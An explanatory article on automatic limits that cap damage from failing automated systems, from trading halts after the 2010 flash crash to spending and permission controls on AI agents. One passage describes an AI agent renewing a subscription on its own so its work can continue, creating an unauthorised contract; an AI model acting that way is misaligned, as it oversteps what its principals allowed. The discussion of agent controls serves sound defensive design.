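# Engineered limits on automated failure, from trading halts to AI agents

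## How a limit turns an open-ended automated failure into a capped one

An engineered limit is a rule, applied without human judgement in the moment, that stops or slows an automated system at a set point. Stock exchanges suspend trading after a steep fall in prices, banks refuse transfers above a certain size, and software companies send an update to a few machines before the rest. These measures cap the damage a fault can do before a person deals with it, but they do not make the underlying system more reliable. US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987. Regulators added halts for individual shares after the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Companies now put similar limits on AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out chains of actions with little supervision.

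Suppose a program that pays a company's suppliers fails, after an update, to record that it has paid an invoice. It finds the invoice still open and pays it again, 100 times a minute. Each payment is for $50, goes to a genuine supplier and passes every check on its own. Nothing in the program will end the loop, so the loss depends on when someone looks at the bank account.

Harm of this sort is open-ended, meaning it keeps growing until something outside the system stops it. Harm is capped when someone can state in advance how large one incident can get. This distinction is separate from severity, since a cap may be enormous and an open-ended harm may turn out small because somebody happened to be watching.

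### Four families of limit

A halt stops the whole system. A circuit breaker is a halt that happens automatically when a measured quantity, such as a price fall, crosses a threshold. A kill switch lets a person or a monitor stop the system at once. A rate limit caps the number of actions per unit of time, and a transaction cap limits the size of one action or of a running total, usually in money. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If a faulty update goes to 1% of 100,000 machines, it breaks 1,000 of them, provided the fault appears before the next stage begins.

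The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to use some form of all four. Before a firm deploys a new algorithm, it must limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the number and value of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues it reaches. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Under the chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, it must block orders of unusually large value and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. The same chapter requires a halt that would suit the invoice program. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches itself off and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

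### The arithmetic

Without a limit, the total loss is about the loss per minute multiplied by the minutes until someone notices the failure and stops it. The invoice program loses $5,000 a minute, so if it runs for 45 minutes, the company loses $225,000.

Scharre (2016) generalized this reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His "damage potential" is the damage that a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it, and it depends on the hazard of the task and the time from failure to correction. An engineer can work out the hazard beforehand but must mostly guess at the time, which depends on who is on duty, whether the alarm reaches them, and how long they need to understand what they are seeing. For weapons, Scharre adds the size of the magazine, because a malfunctioning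 weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets only until it runs out of ammunition, however inattentive its operators are.

A transaction cap and a rate limit do the work of the magazine for systems that have none. Suppose the bank refuses any payment from this program above a size *c* and accepts at most *k* payments an hour. Then over *T* hours

loss per account ≤ *c* × *k* × *T*.

With *c* at $50 and *k* at 200, the program uses up its hourly allowance in two minutes and then has to wait. All 200 payments can go out at the start of an hour, so part of an hour counts as a whole one, *T* is 1, and the loss after 45 minutes is $10,000. (If the bank's counter resets on the clock hour, a failure that runs from 2:40 to 3:25 gets two allowances and costs $20,000. Details like this decide what a limit is worth.)

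The formula still includes *T*, so a rate limit alone slows the harm but leaves it open-ended. A failure that starts on a Friday night can still do a lot of harm by Monday. Capping the harm also requires a limit on *T* or on the running total.

| Limit on the program | Stopped by a person after | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | 4,500 | $225,000 |
| None | 10 hours | 60,000 | $3,000,000 |
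| 200 payments an hour | 45 minutes | 200 | $10,000 |
| 200 payments an hour | 10 hours | 2,000 | $100,000 |
| 200 payments in total, then a halt | 10 hours | 200 | $10,000 |

The bound also has to be calculated from what the limit permits rather than from what the fault happens to do. If the bank accepted payments of up to $5,000 from the program, the bound for 200 payments would be $1 million, even though this fault sends $50 at a time.

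### Five conditions for a real cap

The formula holds only if the world matches its assumptions. There are five of them:

1. The metered quantity, meaning whatever the limit counts, tracks the harm.
2. Every harmful action passes the enforcement point, the place an action must go through for the limit to apply to it.
3. The limit acts faster than the harm grows.
4. The harm stops when the action stops.
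5. Totals across accounts and firms have limits too.

The list is a working tool for comparing the cases in the sections that follow; no regulator or standards body has issued it.

Limits are set in dollars, orders or requests because machines can count those. In the invoice example the harm is financial, so a spending limit measures it directly. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case where the limit fits less well. An AI agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and renews it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be under the transaction limit, yet the company now has a contract that nobody authorised. A spending meter would register one small payment. *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer for running AI agents, is designed to separate budgets from permissions. Its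 budgets limit how much otherwise permissible work may run, and permission for that work must be granted separately.

A limit on bank transfers doesn't cap the invoice program's spending if the program can also pay by company card. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system itself enforces the payment threshold. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, advises companies to prefer deterministic limits, such as access controls that make it impossible for an agent to call a tool, over prompts that tell the agent not to use it. A prompt doesn't enforce a limit, because the action can still go ahead if the model doesn't comply.

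Process engineers use "process safety time" to determine how quickly a safety system must respond. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system must respond within that period under worst-case conditions. If a monitor read the invoice program's ledger every ten minutes, 1,000 payments would go through before it could react, and a nominal cap of 200 payments would have allowed a $50,000 loss. A human overseer may be slower still. Scharre considers a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, and calls the steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control".

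The remedy is to check the limit before the action commits. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes such a check for AI agents that pay for each call to a model. An alert triggered when spending crosses a threshold fires after the money is spent. A check beforehand estimates the most the next call could cost, then either reserves that amount or, if it exceeds the remaining budget, refuses the call. Even then, agents that run in parallel can overshoot a shared budget. Suppose 50 copies of the invoice program all read the counter at 199 payments out of 200. Each copy then makes one more payment, and the total reaches 249. A lock that lets only one copy at a time read the counter and update it prevents the overshoot. Khan's tool instead gives each agent its own part of the budget, and code that would let two agents spend the same part does not compile.

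Each wrong payment causes a single loss, so the total stops growing when the payments stop. A leaked customer list can keep causing harm after the leaking program is off, because people who hold copies can go on sharing them. Switching the program off may also take more than one step. OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task may not invalidate an access token that another service has already received, and that revoking the agent's credentials does not stop work already under way.

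The bound *c* × *k* × *T* applies to only one account. If 1,000 companies run the same faulty update, each within its limit of $10,000 an hour, together they can lose $10 million an hour. Scharre similarly argues that identical weapons share their software flaws, so a military has to consider the total damage that all units of a type operating at one time could do. Someone who wants to do harm can also open more accounts. The order controls in *Resilience of Trading Systems* apply, where appropriate, to exposures by client, instrument, trader, desk and firm. They don't cover total exposures across firms, which need a limit somewhere else, such as at the exchange.

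### What limits cost

A limit on payments counts genuine payments as well as mistaken ones. If the company has 600 genuine invoices to settle in the last hour of the quarter, 400 of them will have to wait. Lowering *k* makes the worst case smaller but these delays more frequent.

Safety engineers have long studied false stops, which they call spurious activation, when a safety system acts without any demand for it. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list lost production, stress on equipment and new hazards during restoration among the consequences. Their teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add that false alarms may make the people who work with the safety system lose confidence in it, and that a false stop can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates for no reason. Checking before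 an action can also tie up money on a prepaid account, because the default estimator in Khan's tool sets aside four to six times what a call turns out to cost.

These drawbacks create pressure to loosen or bypass the limit. European trading rules let a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can drive users to less governed tools, where the limit no longer applies.

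Limits also rise with demand. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* announced that the US central bank's instant-payment network had doubled its maximum payment from $500,000 to make room for larger business uses. The maximum later rose to $10 million, so a single faulty payment can now be twenty times as large as it could under the $500,000 limit. Banks can set lower limits, as well as thresholds on the value and frequency of payments for each type of customer.

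### Capping a loss and reversing it

The limit stops the invoice program but does not recover the $10,000 already paid to the wrong recipients. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running AI agents without checking each action first, treated undoing an action and confining its damage as separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a trading firm's kill switch cancels orders that have not yet been executed but does not reverse completed trades.

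*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The duplicate payments meet only the first requirement. The company knows what it paid, but it cannot take the money back from the supplier's account, and the supplier may have spent it. The company can only seek compensation through a refund, which takes time and depends on the supplier. IMDA lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action, along with permanently deleting data and sending communications.

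Caps matter more when fewer actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call. They rated 203 above the lowest class, which is read-only, and put 115 of those in the highest class, for effects that nobody can undo. These labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance, he agreed with about half of the ratings and raised most of the others. Undoing an action can also do damage. For example, restoring an old copy of a file erases whatever a colleague has written in it since.

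A cap on the number of actions does little when a single action can be both serious and irreversible. An agent limited to one message an hour can still publish a secret in that message. OpenAI therefore asks companies to work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision is required. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

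## The 2010 flash crash and the trading halts built after it

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 5.5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of the loss in the next ninety seconds. Some shares sold for a cent within the same half hour. The market-wide circuit breaker, which US exchanges had operated since 1988, did not trip. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Over the next three years, they introduced halts for individual shares, replaced those halts with moving price bands, and lowered the thresholds of the market-wide breaker.

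Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon from trading records. They published their joint findings on September 30 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

### The afternoon of May 6

Share prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell it to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. The program's target rate of sale was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

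The program effectively had a rate limit, but the limit was a share of trading volume, which is a poor guide to how many contracts a market can absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought some of the first contracts and within minutes began reselling them, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Trades like these raised the volume, which allowed the program to sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because traders are reselling the same contracts to each other, a 9% limit rises from 900 to 4,500 a minute even though no new buyers have entered the market.

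The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the fall to the stock market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the staff findings, by 2:45 some longer-term investors had sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the program, while others had bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the difference, which they did not want to keep. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

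At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. FOW adds that the sell program kept running until 2:51, so the price rose while the original seller was still selling. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although with so few buyers left, the price might have started rising at about that point anyway.

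The pause covered one product on one exchange, and the stock market kept falling. The Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) reported temporary declines of about 37% in Procter & Gamble and 21% in 3M in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, briefly lost over half of their 2:00 p.m. price. One stock that opened and closed above $40 traded at a penny in between.

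Several automatic rules combined to produce these prices. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a set level. Firms that would normally have bought were withdrawing from the market, in many cases because their own software had paused trading. Those pauses limited each firm's losses but left everyone else with fewer buyers. In some shares, the only bids left were stub quotes, offers to buy at a cent that market makers posted as placeholders and never expected to honor. A sell order with no minimum price takes the highest available bids first, so once the real bids were gone, it could be filled at one cent. By 3:00 p.m. buyers had returned and most shares were trading at ordinary prices again.

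### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff presented the $4.1 billion sale as the trigger in a market already short of buyers. They found that high-frequency traders had worsened the fall by selling aggressively or withdrawing. CME reviewed its futures market and concluded that automated trading had helped to steady it. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe as well as the large sale.

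In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with fraud and market manipulation. They alleged that shortly before the crash he placed about $200 million of sell orders he intended to cancel, to create a false impression of selling pressure. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders in the futures market. Nobody had to determine his role before designing a price limit, because the limit responds to price moves regardless of who causes them.

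### Why the market-wide breaker did not trip

The breaker compared the Dow with its previous close. Under thresholds from 1998, a fall of 10% stopped trading in all shares, options and related futures for an hour if it came before 2:00 p.m., and for half an hour if it came between 2:00 and 2:30. After 2:30, only a fall of 20% stopped trading. The Dow's 9.16% fall did not reach the 10% threshold, and a slightly larger fall would not have stopped trading either, because that threshold no longer applied by 2:47.

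The 30-company index being monitored also did not reflect much of the harm. Averaging diluted a collapse in any one of those companies, and a share outside the index could fall to a cent without moving it.

The New York Stock Exchange did have a limit for individual shares. When a share fell by roughly 1% to 3% within 30 seconds, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a slower manual auction. Other exchanges could still trade the share at lower prices in the meantime. The exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed had fallen from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009, so the limit did not cover most trading in those stocks. Schapiro reported that some people thought the slow mode had pushed sell orders onto exchanges with too few buyers on May 6, while others thought it had drawn in new buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

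### Cancelling the worst trades

After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. The canceled trades involved 286 securities by the first count and 326 by the later one.

For a share that last traded at $40, the rule cancelled sales at $16 or less. An investor whose stop-loss order went through at $17 lost $23 a share, and that trade stood. Cancellation could also hurt people who had bought during the fall. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them at $30 a few minutes later. The rule cancels only the purchase, so the trader owes 1,000 shares and must buy them at about $40, for a loss of $10,000. Waghmare and Sufi identify this difficulty with undoing an action after others have acted on it.

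Exchanges set the threshold for cancelling trades case by case after the event, so at 2:45 nobody could know which trades would stand. That uncertainty gives traders a reason to stay out of the market just when it needs buyers. Schapiro called for consistent cancellation rules and for limits that would make cancellation less necessary.

### Single-stock circuit breakers

On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped executing trades in it for five minutes. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the halt, which gave buyers time to come forward. Because the halt applied on all exchanges, sellers could not avoid it by trading elsewhere, as they could with the New York exchange's slow mode.

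According to Moise's *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, this design halted large stocks too often, erroneous trades could trigger it, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. Erroneous trades could trigger the breaker because it reacted to completed trades. A mistaken sale at $30 of a $40 share counted as a 25% move and could halt trading in the stock for everyone, but only after the sale itself had gone through.

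### Limit Up-Limit Down

In April 2013, exchanges began to replace the single-stock breakers with Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that prevents trades outside a moving price band.

The band is a percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The system recalculates this average continuously but moves the reference price only when the two differ by at least 1%. The width of the band depends on the share's previous closing price and on its group. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, along with some heavily traded exchange-traded products. Tier 2 contains the rest. Moise gives the following widths for the rules that took effect on February 24, 2020:

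| Previous closing price | Tier 1, most of the day | Tier 2, most of the day | Both tiers, 3:35 to 4:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.30 or 150%, whichever is less |

Before that date the bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading.

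Take a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $100 at 11:00 a.m. Its band runs from $95 to $105. A breach would go as follows:

1. At 11:02:00 a burst of selling uses up every bid at $95 or above. The best remaining bid is $94.50, and sellers are offering shares at $95. No trade can take place at $94.50, and the share enters a limit state.
2. Over the next 15 seconds, buyers may take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers may withdraw them. In either case the limit state ends and trading continues.
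3. If neither happens, trading pauses on every exchange from 11:02:15 to 11:07:15. Traders can enter and cancel orders.
4. An auction then matches the accumulated orders at a single price. If that price is $93, it becomes the new reference price, and the band now runs from $88.35 to $97.65.

While the first band applies, someone selling 1,000 shares with a reference price of $100 can lose at most $5,000 against that price. On May 6, 2010, a similar sale to a stub quote of one cent would have lost $99,990.

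The band limits the loss on a single trade more firmly than it limits a share's total fall, because the reference price follows the market down. Suppose the same share loses 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly. Its five-minute average is then about 2.5% above the latest price. The reference price can lag that average by another 1%, which puts it about 3.5% above the latest price. The share stays within its band and loses 26% in half an hour without a pause. A permanent cap on the fall would be a mistake, since a company that announces terrible results may really be worth 26% less. The SEC release that Moise quotes describes the pauses as a way "to accommodate more fundamental price moves".

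A share can also get stuck without a pause. If the best bid is $94.50 but the lowest offer is still $96, nobody can sell to that bid. The share is not in a limit state, though, so the 15-second clock does not start. This is called a straddle state, and it can last indefinitely. Straddles are much more common than limit states. Moise counted 55,922 security-days (one security on one day) with a straddle in Tier 2 from January to April 2020, and only 3,451 with a limit state on the way down.

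Pauses became more frequent under the new system, at least at first. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, counted 400 pauses on Nasdaq under the single-stock breakers from June 2010, and 1,113 under Limit Up-Limit Down between April 2013 and June 2014. The rate rose from about 12 a month to about 74. They suggest that the new rule is more sensitive to brief swings because it uses a five-minute average, which responds slowly to price changes. The narrower 5% band for large stocks probably contributed too.

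### The revised market-wide breaker

In 2012 the SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down and new thresholds for the market-wide circuit breaker. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, describes the US rules as of 2020. The breaker now follows the S&P 500 and has thresholds at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous close. If the index closes at 5,000, the next day's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. A fall through either of the first two stops trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall through the third at any time ends trading for the day.

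These changes deal with both reasons the old breaker failed to trip. The S&P 500 fell about as much as the Dow on May 6, so a 7% threshold would have stopped trading shortly before the low at 2:47 p.m. The halt would have prevented some of the one-cent trades, but it would also have kept the market closed until about 3:00 p.m., by which time most prices had recovered without one. The bands on individual shares are therefore more useful for sudden faults that correct themselves in minutes, and the market-wide breaker is better suited to a long, broad fall.

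### What the single-stock pauses did to trading

Economists disagreed about trading halts before 2010. Albert Kyle argued in 1988 that they calm a market by giving traders time to think and by protecting those who offer to buy. Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that a halt only postpones large, rapid price changes until trading resumes.

Hautsch and Horvath tested this on Nasdaq. A share that triggers a pause is already in turmoil, so high volatility afterwards is weak evidence that the pause caused it. They therefore compared 195 pauses in 166 stocks with 1,755 sharp price moves that the same stocks made between January 2009 and May 2010, before pauses existed. Each comparison move exceeded 5% in five minutes and went in the same direction as the move that led to the pause.

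Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as after a comparable price move with no pause, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was about 20% wider for the following hour, which made trading more expensive. Both had started to rise before the pause, which fits the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that the pauses acted as "volatility amplifiers".

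Their results on price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a lasting price, were better. After a sharp rise without a pause, prices took about four minutes to approach their next stable level. With a pause, the error in the price disappeared after the first 30 seconds, judging by the orders traders entered during the pause. After sharp falls, prices settled just as well without a pause. This part of the analysis leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses, after which no stable price appeared within an hour.

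The comparison is limited because it covers only 195 of the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq in the period, or 13%. The method needed actively traded shares with no other pause within two hours. The first breaker paused a share after a 10% move, but a comparison move had to exceed only 5%, so some of the paused shares were probably in more trouble to begin with. That could account for part of the doubling in volatility, though it wouldn't easily explain why volatility was already higher half an hour before the pause.

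In Europe, where each exchange sets its own rules, Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts in 3,360 shares and exchange-traded funds between April and December 2016. They found the opposite result for volatility, which was significantly lower after a halt. Since a halt begins when prices are moving unusually fast, volatility would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Spreads widened, as on Nasdaq, and price discovery did not suffer. The halts also differed from American ones. They averaged about four minutes on most exchanges but 12 on Euronext Brussels, and one on Borsa Italiana lasted 50. Only around half of the exchanges published their thresholds. Keeping thresholds secret makes it harder for traders to rush ahead of a halt, but Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence in earlier research on whether secrecy helps.

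They also found what they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. When the main exchange for a share halted, other exchanges could still trade it, but activity there fell drastically while investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. This suggests that a halt on one exchange can work almost like a halt on all of them if traders look to that exchange for the price. That did not happen on May 6, 2010, when stop-loss orders and other automatic selling continued regardless of what the New York exchange was doing.

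Moise examined Limit Up-Limit Down under much heavier strain, in the first four months of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic hit the markets. Tier 1 shares had 836 security-days with a downward limit state in this period, up from 10 in the last four months of 2019. Prices reversed after 76% of 311 halts in Tier 1 and 79% of 2,539 in Tier 2, whereas they should have kept moving in the same direction if the halts had interrupted a reaction to real news. She infers that most halts came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, which the 15-second limit state should have absorbed without a pause.

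Moise measured the effect of halts on trading by comparing shares that halted with shares that entered a limit or straddle state but did not halt. Spreads were wider in the halted shares, and the estimated effect was about six times as large in Tier 2 as in Tier 1. Price discovery worsened in Tier 2 and did not change measurably in Tier 1. Halts could also harm trading in products that had not halted. SPY keeps trading when some of the S&P 500's shares are paused, and its price jumped more on days with more of those pauses, even after controlling for general market volatility.

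Moise nevertheless concludes that circuit breakers prevented market crashes during the pandemic. Her comparisons cannot establish this, because all the shares in them traded under the same system. A 2015 working paper by Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak, cited by Hautsch and Horvath, offers better evidence on extreme moves. It compared returns before and after pauses were introduced and found that extreme price movements became smaller, although prices then tended to react too little to news. The size of the worst moves is the more direct test of a limit meant to cap harm, while higher volatility and wider spreads are among the limit's drawbacks.

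Some of that harm may be avoidable. Hautsch and Horvath found that having a pause mattered more than its length, and suggest shorter pauses. Moise recommends a longer limit state for smaller stocks, so that a brief shortage of buyers can pass without a halt. They agree that the trigger should account for each share's volatility, since a 5% move can be far more unusual for one company than for another.

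## Trading halts under test in 2015, 2016 and 2020

The trading halts that US exchanges adopted after the flash crash had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when they interrupted trading 1,278 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker, which closed its stock market twice in four days and was then withdrawn. The US market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, after more than 22 years without a halt. Economists have used these episodes to study whether the prospect of a halt makes a market fall worse.

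### August 24, 2015

Prices were already falling steeply before US exchanges opened that Monday. The E-mini futures contract reached its own limit, 5% below Friday's close, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m., so traders lost their usual guide to the market's level just before shares opened. The New York Stock Exchange then opened many of its shares late because it handles part of the opening by hand on volatile days. It had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45, according to the summary of a later SEC staff research note, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

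An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms profit from any gap. If a fund costs $95 while the shares it holds are worth $100, a firm can buy the fund and sell the shares, but it needs reliable share prices to do so. That morning, other exchanges traded New York-listed shares before the New York exchange opened them, but quotes were erratic, and a firm that cannot value a fund has good reason to stop bidding for it. The volume of orders close to the best price fell by more than 90% in exchange-traded products, just as sell orders surged. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) quotes an investment manager who saw some of his funds drop 40% in ten minutes while the shares they held had yet to trade. Another adviser's stop-loss orders, set to sell after a 15% fall, went through at losses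 of 30%.

Late openings do not explain everything. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, also fell much further than the shares it holds, even though Nasdaq opened all of those shares on time.

Of the 1,278 halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halt, but those that halted once tended to halt again. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Ninety halted, 50 of them more than four times and one 11 times. One of the 48 most heavily traded funds halted, compared with 23% of the least traded.

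The rules for reopening help to explain the repeats. After a halt, NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, could set the new price only within a narrow band. If a fund worth $100 last traded at $70 and the band is 5%, it can reopen at no more than $73.50. Buyers who know its value quickly push the price up to the top of its trading band, and it halts again. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which means many halts delayed a recovery. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, also attributed the repeats to market makers often staying out of the reopening auctions.

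Three funds that hold the same S&P 500 shares traded very differently. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price, and their bid-ask spreads widened to about six times the normal size. An iShares fund was halted twice, and between the halts its spread reached more than 250 times the average. The value of the underlying shares can't explain the difference, since it was the same for all three. It is harder to tell whether the halts drove buyers away from the iShares fund or a lack of buyers caused the halts. Each halt also stopped trading in options on the fund, which removed a way for investors to protect themselves.

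The market-wide breaker did not trip, because the index it follows was out of date. The S&P 500 index uses the latest price from each share's home exchange, so a share that had not opened in New York still counted at Friday's close. If shares that make up 35% of the index count at Friday's price while the rest are down 8%, the published fall is 5.2%. That was the index's largest published fall on August 24, when SPY fell as much as 7.8%. With live prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold and triggered a market-wide halt at about 9:35. As in 2010, such a halt would have outlasted the worst of the fall, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40.

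### China's breaker in January 2016

China's securities regulator introduced its circuit breaker after violent price swings in 2015. The breaker tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall in the index from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of the new rule. The first triggered a 15-minute halt, and the index fell to the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 the market closed half an hour after it opened, and the halt took up half of that time. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

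US exchanges had a similar experience on October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 4.54% and tripped the first stage of the breaker then in force. The market reopened half an hour later, fell to the second threshold in 24 minutes and closed for the day. Many in the industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close may have encouraged selling after the first halt. Exchanges raised the thresholds the following year. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six or seven for the current US ones.

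The breaker also added little protection. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists a 10% daily limit on ordinary shares in Shanghai. With that limit, an index of these shares can hardly fall more than 10% in a day, even without a breaker. Closing the market after a 7% fall could prevent at most a further fall of three percentage points, and it stopped all trading for the rest of the day.

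In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the halts failed to steady prices, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so the result may not apply to markets where institutions dominate.

### How the prospect of a halt can speed up a fall

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the magnet effect can arise even among investors who never panic and know exactly how the breaker works.

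Their model has two investors, one stock and one trading day. The stock pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and news about its size arrives continuously. One investor judges the dividend's prospects correctly, while the other is too pessimistic by 2% a day. They trade because they disagree. The more optimistic investor borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares than his own money would cover. The pessimist sells short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

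Without a breaker, the price is an average of their two valuations, weighted by wealth:

price = 1 / (*w*₁/*V*₁ + *w*₂/*V*₂),

where *w* is an investor's share of total wealth and *V* is the price he thinks fair. If the optimist holds 90% of the wealth and values the share at $100, and the pessimist values it at $98, the price is $99.80.

With a breaker, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5%. Nobody can sell during the closure, however bad the news. An investor who had borrowed to buy shares could lose everything and still be in debt, so the optimist has to pay off his loan before the market closes. He can raise the money only by selling shares to the pessimist, who will not pay more than he thinks they are worth. The pessimist's valuation therefore sets the price at the moment of the halt, however little wealth he has. In the example, the price is $98 instead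 of $99.80.

The optimist anticipates this and starts to sell as the price nears the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because investors expect a smaller dividend and because the halt is closer. Chen and colleagues set the volatility of the underlying news at 3% a day. A quarter of the way through the day, price volatility at the threshold is 6%, compared with about 3% without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 4.5%, because a halt would then leave investors unable to trade for less time.

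Greater volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes. In the model, this increase in likelihood is the magnet effect. A regulator who counts how often prices fell 5% before a breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often a 5% breaker will trip. With a breaker in the model, the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices exceeds 6.5% less often, but gaps of 4.5% to 6.5% become more common.

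A halt can help or hurt investors, depending on why they trade. The pessimist in this model bets on a mistaken belief and loses money on average, so closing the market protects him from those losses. Other people trade to share risk. For example, someone whose job and savings depend on the same industry may want to sell shares in it to an investor who can more easily bear a loss. A halt leaves that person holding the risk when it matters most. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a breaker can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on which motive is stronger.

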